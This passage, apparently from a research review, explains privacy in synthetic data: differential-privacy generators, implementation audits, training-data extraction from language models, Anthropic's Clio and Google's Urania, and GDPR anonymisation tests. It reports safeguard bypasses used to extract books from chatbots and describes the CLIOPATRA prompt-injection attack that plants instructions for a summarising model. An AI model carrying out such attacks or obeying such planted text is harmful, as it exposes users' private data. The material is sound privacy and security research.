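In each round, AIM, the generator that McKenna and colleagues designed, looks for a marginal that its current model reproduces badly and that matters for the analyses users have planned. This comparison uses the real data, so AIM chooses at random, with higher probabilities for marginals that score better on these two criteria. It then measures the chosen marginal with noise and refits the model to all the noisy counts so far. As *PRISMA* (2026) explains, each round uses some of the privacy budget on both the choice and the measurement. When the budget runs out, AIM draws synthetic records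 from the final model.

With noise of this kind, privacy loss accumulates more slowly than the simple addition rule implies. For ten marginals measured as above, adding the epsilons gives a total of 3.4, but an exact calculation gives about 1.2, not counting the privacy loss from choosing the marginals.

In McKenna and colleagues' tests, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than the next best method's. MST, a simpler related method, measures pairs of columns that link all the columns in a tree. *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) presents MST as a successor to the generator that won a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

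Neural generators that offer differential privacy usually rely on DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD calculates how each record in a batch would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size down to that size, then sums the changes and adds random noise. The size limit keeps any single record from changing the model much, and the noise hides most of the change it does make. Handling each record separately makes training slower. In a GAN, only the discriminator needs to be trained this way, because the generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator.

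### Two public releases

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published differentially private synthetic records of single births in 2014, with ε = 9.98 and δ = 0. The table has 165,915 rows and six columns, including the mother's age and the baby's weight. In *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, Hod and Canetti (2024) describe how they designed the release with the ministry.

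The designers first proposed a set of noisy statistics, which officials rejected because they wanted one row per birth. Officials also objected to synthetic data, partly because the public might regard the data as fake. They accepted it once the designers required the synthetic rows to pair up closely enough with the real ones. Later, two officials asked for a form of 5-anonymity, and the group settled on a rule that no row could be unique. Hod and Canetti call this "face privacy", meaning that the table looks private to the people it concerns, whether or not the rule prevents any attack. The designers met the rule by altering the finished synthetic table, which used none of the privacy budget because it was post-processing.

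The table also had to pass accuracy tests on statistics such as averages and regressions. These tests compared the table with the real births, so the designers included them in the privacy guarantee, along with the choice of generator and settings. The ministry published the accuracy results with differential privacy as well.

*Aim High, Stay Private* reports the accuracy lost in a smaller release, using AIM on data from about 600 US students who wore sleep-tracking rings and answered weekly surveys. R² measures how well a model predicts stress from the survey answers, with 1 as a perfect score. The other columns show how stress scores changed with each week of term and with each hour of sleep above a student's own average.

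| Epsilon | R² | Effect of a week | Effect of an hour's sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.710 | −0.331 | −0.897 |
| 1 | 0.386 | −0.048 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.680 | −0.210 | −0.316 |
| 10 | 0.693 | −0.334 | −0.214 |
| 20 | 0.641 | −0.270 | −0.944 |

The paper recommends an epsilon of 5 as a good balance. That is reasonable for prediction, but a researcher who used those data to study how sleep affects stress would find an effect about a third of its real size. With an epsilon of 1, more sleep appears to increase stress. The results also rise and fall as epsilon grows, so one synthetic table per setting is weak evidence for choosing between 5 and 20.

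At an epsilon of 10, a membership attack on eight of the most easily linked records did little better than guessing. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attack relied on the distance to the closest synthetic record.

### Small groups and repeated records

Noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. A standard deviation of 10 is about 4 per cent of a count of 240 but 83 per cent of a count of 12. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite evidence that differential privacy in the US census distorted the figures for small and minority communities more than others, which raised concerns about unfair funding. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a generator that hides whether any one person is in its training data cannot report accurately on a group of two or three.

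The guarantee also does not protect secrets that members of a group have in common. If epsilon is 1 for each person's record, it is 30 for a group of 30 people, which gives the group practically no protection. The small ethnic community in the earlier example could therefore get less accurate statistics and still have its high rate of hereditary disease exposed.

Two releases with the same published epsilon can also offer quite different protection, because the guarantee depends on what counts as one record and how neighbouring datasets are defined. If a patient has 20 hospital visits in a file and the generator protects each visit with an epsilon of 1, the limit for the patient may be as high as 20. Similarly, in a study that surveys students every week, protecting one weekly answer is much weaker than protecting a student. Some developers define neighbours as datasets in which one record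 replaces another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so an epsilon of 1 when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record may be 2 under this definition.

### Checking the proof with attacks

A proof applies to an algorithm, and the program that implements it may contain mistakes. To audit a program, a tester runs it many times on two neighbouring datasets and tries to tell the outputs apart with a membership attack. The definition requires the attack's true positive rate (TPR) to be at most e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging this gives a lower limit for the real epsilon:

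ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR).

If an attack correctly identifies 20 per cent of members and wrongly flags 2 per cent of non-members, epsilon is at least 2.3, so a program with a claimed epsilon of 1 must be faulty. Testers use cautious estimates of both rates to allow for chance. If this lower bound is far below the claimed epsilon, the attack may be weak or the proof may overstate the leak.

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six programs and trained 10,000 models for each experiment. The table shows the lower limits they found for three of the programs at a claimed epsilon of 4.

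| Program | Attack on the synthetic table | Attack with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST (Smartnoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN (NIST) | 0.00 | 3.02 |

For DPWGAN, a generative adversarial network, the attacker could also interfere with training. The testers got these results on artificial datasets with only a handful of records. An ordinary attacker would have far less success, but the zeros show that a failed attack on the synthetic table is weak evidence of privacy.

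Four of the six programs broke their guarantee by reading the possible values of each column directly from the real data, which exposes people like the lone patient from Tuvalu. The testers' shadow-model attack found a violation in 16 of 24 experiments, but distance to closest record found a violation in only seven of those 16. In the other nine, the shadow-model attack had an AUC of at least 0.95, while the distance score performed close to random guessing.

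Other faults were harder to spot. One program reused the same random seed, which made its noise predictable. Another had passed expert review in a NIST competition, but it used the exact number of real records to decide when to stop training. In an audit with one unusual setting, its epsilon was estimated to be at least 35.8, although the claimed value was 0.1.

*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) found worse problems in PATE-GAN, a popular generator that is supposed to train several discriminators on separate parts of the data and pass on only their noisy votes. All six available versions, three of them by some of PATE-GAN's own developers, leaked more than their claimed epsilon of 1 allows. The paper reports 19 privacy violations. Two versions trained a single discriminator on all the data. One of these also used the wrong Python operator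 for exponentiation, which distorted the noise calculation.

None of the six matched the accuracy in the original paper. The first version came close only when the testers gave it the exact proportion of each outcome in the training data, which is itself a leak. The testers reported the faults in June 2024, and nobody had fixed them by February 2025.

All these audits need the program and thousands of training runs. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) proposes auditing the synthetic data directly, whatever generator produced them. Hod and Canetti conclude that a data holder's privacy proof must cover every step that depends on the real data, including choosing the model, tuning it, and deciding whether the result is good enough to publish. If a data holder trains 20 private generators and releases the one closest to the real data, the generators' individual proofs do not cover that choice.

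### Replacing epsilon with a curve

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the alarming figures for large epsilons come mostly from poor methods of converting epsilon into risk. If the noise in the hospital file's counts had a standard deviation of 1, epsilon would be about 4.4 with δ at 0.00001, and the general formula would permit an accuracy of 98.8 per cent. Yet no method of telling two such counts apart can be right more than 69 per cent of the time. Epsilon is high because it has to cover very rare outputs that reveal a lot, even though most outputs reveal little.

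They therefore use the whole trade-off curve f of a mechanism, where f(α) is the lowest possible false negative rate for an attack with false positive rate α. If an attacker would succeed with probability b without the output, then

success with the output ≤ 1 − f(b).

The same limit applies to re-identifying someone, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an article from the European health data project SYNTHIA, gives an example in which the apparent maximum risk falls from 99 to 26 per cent. More exact limits also let developers add less noise. In one text classification test, Kulynych and colleagues raised accuracy from 52 to 70 per cent at the same level of risk.

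They also applied their method to the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which have an epsilon of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline b. An earlier refinement lowers this limit to 73 points, and their curve lowers it to 52. The guarantee limits the attacker, but a possible gain of 52 points is still large.

Kulynych and colleagues' figures for specific attacks need more careful reading. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they report that an attacker could gain almost no accuracy, because guessing that everyone is healthy is already right 99.99 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the few people who are ill are protected. They also warn that data holders could make a release look safer by choosing a convenient baseline.

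### The dispute over epsilon

The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed in recommendation R11 that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that differentially private data need the same membership and attribute tests as any other synthetic data. Two of the 13 experts were uncertain, mainly because they thought a small epsilon should be enough. But researchers have treated 0.1, 1, 4 and anything under 10 as small or acceptable, and real releases have used values from 0.1 to more than 18.

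Ganev and De Cristofaro trust differential privacy far more. They compare it with similarity metrics and conclude that only differential privacy offers robust protection, provided developers apply it properly.

| | Differential privacy | Similarity metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the assessment | The training process | One finished table |
| People covered | Everyone, including outliers | The average or near-average person |
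| Typical error | Overstates realistic risk | Understates risk |
| More tables from the same model | No further cost | A new comparison with real data each time |
| Effect on accuracy | Reduces it, especially for small groups | None in itself |
| Use in practice | Slow and easy to get wrong | Fast and simple |

The two sides agree about similarity metrics, which the panel also rejected as stand-alone evidence. They disagree about how far a data holder can rely on a proof with a large epsilon. R11 is right that an epsilon of 10 is uninformative on its own, since the general formula then allows an attacker to be right almost every time. But it goes too far in dismissing every value that isn't close to 0, because the mechanism's trade-off curve can give a much tighter limit. Experiments suggest that mechanisms with large epsilons often protect people in practice, as PrivBayes did with an epsilon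 of 10 in tests by Scassola and colleagues.

The audits support the other half of R11, because an attack may reveal a programming mistake that a proof can't rule out. But the panel recommends attacks that use only synthetic data. Attacks of that kind found no leak from MST at an epsilon of 4, although a stronger attacker showed that the actual epsilon was at least 3.1.

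## Models that generate text and images

k-anonymity groups records by their quasi-identifiers, but a document or a photograph has no columns from which to choose them. Evaluators of models that generate text or images instead test whether a model reproduces its training data, often by planting artificial records and looking for traces of them. Rules about the size of a crowd are still in use in at least one area, the systems with which AI companies summarise what people ask their chatbots.

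### Text without columns

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on doctors' notes, and one note describes a 93-year-old former lighthouse keeper whose daughter runs the bakery opposite the hospital. Software can delete his name, address and patient number, but many people in town would still recognise him. A data holder is unlikely to list a patient's former job or his daughter's business as quasi-identifiers. Treating every word as a quasi-identifier would not help, because hardly any two notes are identical, so nearly every note would have k = 1. The Netflix ratings had the same problem to a lesser degree.

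It is also unclear what to count. The same patient may appear in dozens of notes, in letters between his doctors and in his daughter's emails, so ten similar documents may concern one person. A writer's habitual phrases can link documents that name nobody.

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) tested how much removing names protects privacy. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canaries, which are invented records planted in training data so that an evaluator can look for traces of them later. Each canary described a fictitious patient taking a medicine with a made-up name, such as "Mabsartinib", that a model could have learned only from the canary. The researchers planted some canaries once and others 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, then fine-tuned (further trained) two existing language models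 on the records. To look for leaks, they gave each model either the record up to the medicine or a question about the patient, and measured the probability that the model would produce the made-up name next.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaced names, addresses and similar details with placeholders in one version of the records. Models trained on that version generally leaked the repeated canaries about as much as models trained on the unedited records. The filter left the medicines in place because they are not personal identifiers.

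Training with DP-SGD, the differentially private method, at an epsilon of 8 worked much better. So did having a language model rewrite each record and replace any rare detail with a plausible fiction, so that "Mabsartinib" became the real drug imatinib. Rewriting preserved more of the models' usefulness than DP-SGD did, but it has no formal privacy guarantee. The test also favours rewriting, because a made-up word is easier to spot as rare than an unusual combination of ordinary words, such as those describing the lighthouse keeper.

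DP-SGD's guarantee did not cover the repeated canaries either, because an epsilon of 8 for one record becomes 512 for 64 copies. The canaries leaked little in experiments, but this does not follow from the proof.

### The probability of a training passage

Extraction means prompting a model so that it reproduces part of its training data. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the usual test, an evaluator takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (about 38 words). Verbatim extraction requires an exact match, while near-verbatim extraction allows a few changes.

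In this test, the evaluator has the first half of the document, which an outsider may not have. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) therefore distinguishes the "discoverable" memorisation that this test measures from "extractable" memorisation, which an attacker can exploit without access to the training data.

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt and a continuation t₁, …, t₅₀, the probability of the whole continuation is

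p = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prompt, t₁, …, t₄₉).

Many evaluators look only at the greedy output, which takes the most probable token at every step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can miss extractable text, using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and the older model Llama 1 13B. The greedy output differed slightly from the book, so a strict test would have found no extraction. Yet the exact passage had a probability of 0.143, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts. The probability of producing a version within five edits of the original was at least 0.716.

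They then tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in those data. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001, which over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

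On the same model, the broadest test detected four times as much extraction as the narrowest. Extraction rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so the extra cases are unlikely to be coincidences.

### Memorised or merely predictable

Shorter passages need more care, because a model can complete a common phrase that it has never seen in that exact context. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each result with similar text from outside the training data. The evaluator scores these control passages first, then sets a threshold that only a chosen share of them exceed. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores above the threshold.

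When prompted for continuations of only 10 tokens, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the controls. About 24 per cent of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. The controls serve the same purpose as the non-member baseline in attribute inference.

For Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, some thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage with a probability just above that counts as memorised, but an attacker would need around 10²⁷ attempts to make the model output it. Someone who can read the model's probabilities could still use the passage to show that the book was in the training data.

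Commercial chatbots hide most of these probabilities and have safeguards against reproducing protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a few opening words of a book, repeatedly asked for more, and counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. For two of the models, they first had to get around the safeguards.

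| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less. A famous novel is also a poor stand-in for a private letter, because copies and quotations of it are widely available online. But the result shows that safeguards on a chatbot's answers can fail to stop it from revealing memorised text.

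### Two meanings of k

Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this repetition into account in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). A string s is k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and

number of training documents that contain s ≤ k.

A model can learn the spelling of a common word without raising privacy concerns, because the word appears in many documents. A person's name and phone number may appear in only a few, so a model that reproduces them has memorised something much closer to private information.

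| | k-anonymity | k-eidetic memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| What k counts | Released records that look alike | Training documents that contain a string |
| Data needed | The released table | The training data and the model |
| Does it require evidence of a leak? | No | Yes, someone must be able to extract the string |
| Meaning of a small k | A person is easier to single out | The memorised string is rarer |

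Unlike k-anonymity, this measure examines both the training data and the model's output, but it counts documents rather than people. If a patient's phone number appears at the foot of 40 emails, it occurs in 40 documents but still belongs to one man. The repetition also puts him at greater risk by making the number easier to extract. Zhao and colleagues found that canaries generally leaked more when they occurred more often. In an edited table, by contrast, 40 matching rows would help to hide 40 people.

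### Traces in synthetic text

A hospital might keep its fine-tuned model private and publish only text the model has written. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested whether such text reveals who was in the training data. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each dataset and included about half of them in training, 12 times each. The model then wrote as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

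The attacker in this version of the membership game has only the synthetic text. One attack counts which words follow which, and checks whether the canary's word pairs are more probable in the synthetic text than in text from four reference models. A second finds the synthetic texts that share the most words with the canary, much as distance to closest record does for tabular data. The table gives the AUC for both attacks and for one with access to the model's probabilities. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

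| Data | Canaries | Model access | Text only, word pairs | Text only, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary reviews | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Film reviews | Unusual artificial text | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| News | Ordinary articles | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| News | Unusual artificial text | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The synthetic text leaks information about the training data, though much less than the model does. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

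A search for copied sentences would have missed this leak, because the evidence was small shifts in how often words occurred together. In a related test with 50-word canaries, an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it was not.

The choice of canary matters too. Strange text is the easiest to detect for someone with access to the model, but the model rarely writes anything like it when asked for a film review. An evaluator who plants random strings and finds no trace of them in the output may therefore conclude too quickly that it is safe. On film reviews, Meeus and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.76 by using canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending.

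### Membership in a large training corpus

In these experiments, the evaluators decided what went into the training data. Testers of large pretrained models usually can't do this, and companies seldom publish a full list of the data they used. Retraining such a model with and without one document would also cost far too much.

Even when the training data is public, fair examples of non-members are hard to find. A news article the developers left out may still be in the training data as a slightly different version from another website. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as a non-member only if nothing close to it appears in the training data.

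Articles written after training ended avoid most of this problem, but they cover different events from the older articles. An attack that only looked for references to 2026 would separate new articles from old ones almost perfectly without using the model. Differences in date may therefore produce a high AUC, and near-copies among the supposed non-members may produce a low one.

### Images

Image generators can also reproduce their training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard attack, which Carlini and colleagues developed. For text-to-image models, they generated 500 images from each caption and flagged the caption if at least 10 were nearly identical, since a model that had learned only general patterns should produce more variety. They then checked the flagged images against the training data. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard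 dataset of small images, their attack recovered 1,280 training images, but it relied on having a searchable copy of the training set.

Medical collections are usually much smaller, which makes memorisation more likely. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a study in which models trained on a small set of angiography images (which show blood vessels) leaked 59 per cent of their training data, while those trained on a larger set of knee scans leaked 33 per cent.

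*TRAP* (2026) cites Knolle and colleagues' audit of medical imaging models, in which the membership attack barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients. A disproportionate number of those patients came from under-represented groups.

### Minimum cluster sizes for chatbot conversations

AI companies want to know how people use their chatbots without having staff read private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for this:

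1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. A language model checks the descriptions, and the system removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

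Tamkin and colleagues considered k-anonymity and differential privacy hard to apply to such rich descriptions, so they relied on tests instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's protection as "loosely based" on k-anonymity.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced that Anthropic had given each of three outside research groups aggregated results from about 250,000 conversations. Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's appendix to the announcement (2026), the specialists could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to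 raise the minimum number of users substantially.

The minimum protects people with unusual requests. If only three accounts discuss a rare disease and they form their own cluster, nobody outside the system sees it. But it does not control what the description of a larger cluster contains. The description of a cluster of 50 conversations about kidney disease could still mention one patient's lighthouse, and only the language models' instructions and any human review could prevent this.

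Readers can also sometimes work out a suppressed number. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, 70 per cent with low frustration and 29 per cent with medium, so the missing conversation must have high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

### When an attacker supplies the crowd

A minimum cluster size also assumes that the other conversations come from unrelated people. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when those conversations come from an attacker. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real public chats and added invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to find out the disease.

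When a cluster needed at least 50 conversations, the attacker planted 49 that resembled the target's and contained hidden instructions for the summarising model. The cluster could then reach the minimum only if another conversation joined it, ideally the target's. When the system used Claude models, the attacker identified the disease for 39 per cent of targets, compared with 22 per cent for guessing from the known details alone. A cautious attacker, who answered only when a cluster description revealed a disease, gave an answer for 17 per cent of targets and was right every time. With 100,000 chats in the system and five known symptoms, this attacker still identified the disease for 2 per cent of targets, again without error.

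Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Sampling is a serious obstacle. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 for 49 to be selected, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included.

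The risk to any particular user therefore seems small, but the minimum size does little to reduce it. Raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would require the attacker to plant about ten times as many conversations, whereas random sampling can leave the target out of the study altogether.

### Noise instead of a crowd

Urania, which *SHIP* (2026) describes as a differentially private version of Clio, limits what any one conversation can contribute. It adds noise when finding cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, then drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another language model then writes each cluster's description using only the most common keywords.

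An attacker gains little here by planting 49 conversations. The target's conversation adds at most one to the size of a cluster and one to each of five keyword counts, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the data.

Urania's summaries lose a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each epsilon below is the total for all steps, including the choice of the keyword list.

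| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

At the settings that keep most topics, epsilon is so large that the general formula rules out little. A language model used as a judge chose the private summaries in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of quality because both kinds of summary scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average. Google still considers the method good enough to use on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to people's requests to generate and edit images.

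Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is much weaker for someone who discusses an illness in 30 conversations. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. Clio sets a minimum for accounts as well as conversations, but one person can open several accounts.

Neither system's unit covers people whom others write about. If the lighthouse keeper's daughter asks a chatbot about his illness every week, the conversations belong to her account, and he may not have one. To protect him as a person, the data holder would have to recognise him in every conversation that mentions him and treat those conversations as a single record.

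## Singling out, linkability and inference as legal tests

A privacy metric can help decide whether data protection law applies to a release. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identified or identifiable people. It doesn't cover data that are effectively anonymous, and neither does UK law. If a hospital's synthetic table is anonymous, the hospital may publish it, sell it or keep it indefinitely, and patients have no right to see or delete anything in it. A metric that misses leaks can therefore lead the hospital to deny patients these rights even though the table still exposes information about them.

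Making the synthetic table raises a separate legal question, because the generator learns from real records. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) confirm that anonymisation itself needs a legal basis.

### The 2014 criteria and the motivated intruder

The board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, published an opinion on anonymisation techniques in 2014. Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party's Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* summarises the three risks it named:

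- singling out, where someone isolates the records that identify an individual;
- linkability, where someone connects records about the same person, in one database or several;
- inference, where someone deduces a person's attributes from other values in the data.

The opinion then rated common techniques by whether each risk remained.

| Technique | Singling out | Linkability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
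| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| l-diversity | No | Yes | Maybe not |
| Differential privacy | Maybe not | Maybe not | Maybe not |

On singling out, k-anonymity thus got a better rating than differential privacy.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". Data holders are supposed to check this by imagining a motivated intruder. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, this intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and makes enquiries, such as questioning people who know the individual. The ICO is reviewing its guidance because of a data law passed in June 2025.

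A motivated intruder could easily ask around about a 93-year-old in a synthetic table. Training 1,000 shadow generators to attack one person is probably beyond a reasonably competent intruder, but that may change. The EDPB observes that most documented attacks already run on ordinary hardware, and expects AI agents to further reduce the resources they need.

### A mathematical version of singling out

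In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2020) turned the first criterion into a definition that a release can pass or fail. The attacker sees the release and writes a description, called a predicate, such as "born on 30 April". The attack succeeds if exactly one record in the original data fits, even if the attacker doesn't know the person's name.

Some descriptions succeed by luck. If a predicate fits a share w of the population (its weight), the chance that it fits exactly one of n randomly drawn people is

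n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1).

If all birthdays are equally common, "born on 30 April" has a weight of 1/365. In a file of 365 people, it isolates someone with probability (364/365)³⁶⁴, or about 37 per cent. The probability is almost the same for any large file of n people when the weight is 1/n, because it approaches 1/e as n grows. An attacker can isolate someone this way without seeing any release.

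Cohen and Nissim therefore consider only predicates so rare that a guess would almost never isolate anyone. A description that fits one person in 50 million isolates somebody in a random file of 1,000 people only 0.002 per cent of the time. If an attacker who has seen the release succeeds much more often, the release has enabled singling out.

k-anonymity fails this test. Suppose a 5-anonymous file of 1,000 people has many columns, and the values shared by one equivalence class fit only one person in ten million. The file hides exact birth dates. The attacker takes the description of the class and adds "born in the first six days of a month", which is true of about a fifth of people. The chance that exactly one of the five members fits is

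5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41.

The full description fits one person in 50 million, yet it isolates someone 41 per cent of the time. A larger k hardly helps, because the attacker can choose a condition that one in k people meet, and the chance of isolating someone never falls below about 37 per cent. The attack does not use the sensitive column, so diverse diagnoses within the class do not prevent it. It requires classes with rare descriptions, whereas in a table with two or three coarse columns, each class may fit thousands of people in the population.

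Differential privacy does satisfy the definition. When δ is zero, a predicate based on the output is at most e^ε times as likely to fit a given person as it would be if that person's record had been left out. Adding this up over n people gives

chance of isolating someone ≤ e^ε × n × w.

For the same file and a weight of one in 50 million, the limit is 0.005 per cent at an epsilon of 1 but 44 per cent at an epsilon of 10. The theorem guarantees security for a fixed epsilon as files grow and the weights shrink towards zero, but it does not make every differentially private release safe.

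Cohen and Nissim conclude that the 2014 opinion was wrong about k-anonymity. They treat their definition as a minimum, since a release that meets it may still allow linkage or inference. The GDPR does not require a name for someone to be identified, and the EDPB regards people as identified once someone can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently. But an attacker would struggle to act on a description that includes an unpublished birth date. The result refutes the claim that k-anonymity rules out singling out, but it is weaker evidence of how often people come to harm.

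### Anonymeter's three tests

Giomi and colleagues (2023) built Anonymeter, an open-source tool that scores synthetic tables on all three criteria. Each test attacks people in the training data and people in a holdout set, and calculates

risk = (success on training data − success on holdout data) ÷ (1 − success on holdout data).

If an attack succeeds for 30 per cent of the training records and 20 per cent of the holdout records, the risk is 0.125. The tool also compares each attack with random guessing, because an attack that does no better than guessing provides no evidence about safety.

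Anonymeter tests singling out by finding rare values and combinations of values in the synthetic table and predicting that exactly one real person has each. It tests inference by finding the synthetic record closest to a target on the known columns and using that record's value in the hidden column as the guess.

Linkability is harder to define when no synthetic row belongs to a real person. Anonymeter tests whether the synthetic table helps an attacker connect two other datasets. Suppose a pharmacy's list gives age and medicines, and a gym's list gives sex and BMI, so the lists share no column. The attacker finds the synthetic rows closest to a pharmacy entry and those closest to a gym entry. If a row appears in both groups, the attacker concludes that the two entries describe one person. The row can link them even if it doesn't fully resemble anybody. With five rows in each group and 1,000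 rows in the table, two unrelated entries would share a row by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time.

Giomi and colleagues found that linkability was the lowest of the three risks, and took this as evidence that synthetic records do not correspond one-to-one with real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro think the risk looked low because the test is weak. They object that Anonymeter measures distances between particular tables and does not examine the generator, and they cite later work in which its linkability score barely detected leaks from generators that were clearly not private. They also doubt Giomi and colleagues' suggestion that differential privacy adds little protection. A test that misses most leaks would show little improvement even if differential privacy stopped them.

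The holdout comparison is still sound, so a high Anonymeter score deserves attention, but a low score is only weak evidence that the privacy risk is low. The French regulator, CNIL, reviewed the tool and saw no reason why its methods could not assess the three criteria, but left data holders to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### From criteria to attacks

Ganev and De Cristofaro match each criterion to a type of attack on the generator. A successful attack is evidence that the risk remains. They acknowledge what each attack can miss.

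| Criterion | Attack | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: query the model with and without a target's record and look for a change | Unique combinations of values in synthetic records |
| Linkability | Membership inference | Direct links between synthetic records and outside databases |
| Inference | Attribute inference, counting only the extra accuracy for people in the training data | Other forms of inference, since the mapping is not exhaustive |
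| All three | Reconstruction of whole records | Leaks that fall short of a whole record |

The mapping is least developed for singling out. They list five published membership attacks under linkability, but no specific attack under singling out.

Membership inference is also an imperfect proxy for linkability. The 2014 criterion concerned two records about the same person, whereas a membership attack connects a record the attacker already holds to the training data as a whole. The EDPB discusses membership under inference, giving the example of an attacker who works out that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A "linkability score" may therefore refer to Anonymeter's test of linking two lists or to a membership attack, and readers have to check which.

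Similarity scores fit the criteria even less well. In *Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics, and Regulatory (Non-)Compliance*, Ganev (2024) drew 1,000 synthetic tables from a known distribution without training on anyone's data. Only 274 passed all three usual tests (identical matches, distance to closest record and the nearest neighbour ratio). None of the tables could have exposed anyone, so a data holder who relied on these tests would have reached different legal conclusions by chance.

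Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that synthetic data without further protection do not meet the legal standard, and that differential privacy can meet it when developers apply it properly. They do not say how small epsilon must be, and note that neither researchers nor regulators have agreed on a value.

### The European board on models and synthetic data

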